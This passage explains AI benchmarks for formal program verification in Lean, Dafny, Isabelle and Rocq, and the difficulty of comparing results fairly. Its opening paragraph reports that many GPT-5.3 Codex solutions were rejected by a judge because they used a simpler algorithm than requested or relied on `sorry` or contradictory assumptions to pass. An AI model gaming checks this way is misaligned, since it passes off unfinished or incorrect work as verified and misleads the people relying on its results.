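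Without the judge, GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean score would have been twice as high, at 23.4%. Some of the programs it rejected used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which a specification that covers only the output can't rule out. Others relied on `sorry` or a contradictory assumption, which a stricter grader such as Comparator would have caught without a language model.

Li and colleagues compare Goedel-Code-Prover's 62.3% on the Lean version of AlgoVeri with Gemini 3 Flash's 40.3% in Dafny, and conclude that Lean can compete despite its weaker automation. They acknowledge that the two systems had different budgets. The tasks also differed, because Goedel-Code-Prover started from a finished program and Gemini had to write one. A fair test would give the same agent the same task and budget in both languages.

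For Isabelle and Rocq, the closest match is the benchmark in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026). A verification condition is a logical statement that a verifier generates from a program and its specification. If all the conditions are true, the program is correct. Xu and colleagues took 600 conditions from sources including the Linux kernel and the small operating system Contiki, and used fixed rules to translate each one into Isabelle, Lean and Rocq. They had removed the hints that programmers add for automated solvers, but the solvers they tried could still prove 22% of the conditions.

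In January 2026, language models did much worse than those solvers in all three languages. With one attempt, the best specialised prover solved 2.08% of the conditions and the best general model 1.19%. By October, EasyProver had proved 588 of the 600 in Lean and disproved nine. Xu and colleagues had expected every condition to be provable, since the original programs had already passed verification, so at least those nine must have been converted incorrectly. Nobody has published a comparable run in Isabelle or Rocq, and it is unclear whether today's agents are as good in those languages as in Lean.
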